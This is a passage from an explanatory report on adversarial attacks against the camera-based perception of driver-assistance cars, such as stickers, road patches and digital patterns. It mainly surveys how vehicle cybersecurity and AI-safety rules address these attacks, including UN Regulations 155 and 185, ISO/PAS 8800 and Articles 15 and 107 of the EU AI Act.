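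All of these cases were researchers' tests, and none involved an unsuspecting driver. Tesla said in 2019 that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in Tencent Keen Security Lab's report, but that is a manufacturer's statement about its own cars and is now seven years old. A real attack might also be hard to recognise, because an attacker could remove a sticker or delete a digital pattern afterwards. The crash might then look like an ordinary perception failure, such as those in glare and fog that US regulators have investigated.

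### Cybersecurity and safety rules

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the rules for approving a vehicle's cybersecurity and the management system its manufacturer uses to maintain it. Its latest supplement took effect on 10 January 2025. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the regulation covers passenger cars, goods vehicles and trailers with at least one electronic control unit, and closely matches the industry standard ISO 21434.

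Protecting a car's electronics from intruders directly defends against universal patterns over the whole frame, but it does little against a billboard or road patch, which the car's camera would still capture. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the amendments to Regulation 155 under review in September 2026. They concern vehicles built in several stages, the roles of approval authorities, and separate approval of components, not adversarial images.

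In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles (ISO, 2024). It covers unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults in AI components. It includes safety requirements, training data, testing, and monitoring after a car is on the road. Its scope does not list deliberate attacks as a cause, although a network that is easily misled by a patch could be said to have inadequate outputs. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026.

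Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum adopted its first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The rules are UN Regulation 185 and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. Under UN procedure, a new regulation takes effect no sooner than six months after adoption, so Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early October 2026.

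According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation requires manufacturers to have a safety management system and to test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads. They must also present a safety case, a documented argument that the system can drive safely, and monitor the system after release. In July 2026, the UN's cybersecurity group still had to review the regulation's provisions on cybersecurity and software, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

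These rules would not cover the Autopilot and openpilot versions described above, because both were driver-assistance systems that relied on a person to take over. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws and standards with a well-known clause on adversarial examples. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to make a model err. The clause does not apply directly to AI in vehicles covered by EU type-approval law, under which authorities approve new vehicle types for sale.

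The EU AI Act can affect production vehicles through Article 107. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 107 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858* reproduces the article's wording. When the European Commission adopts detailed type-approval rules for AI systems that serve as safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. In March 2025, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) described such vehicle-specific rules as still to come. The Commission does not have to copy Article 15, so what carmakers must do about adversarial examples will depend on how it writes those rules.
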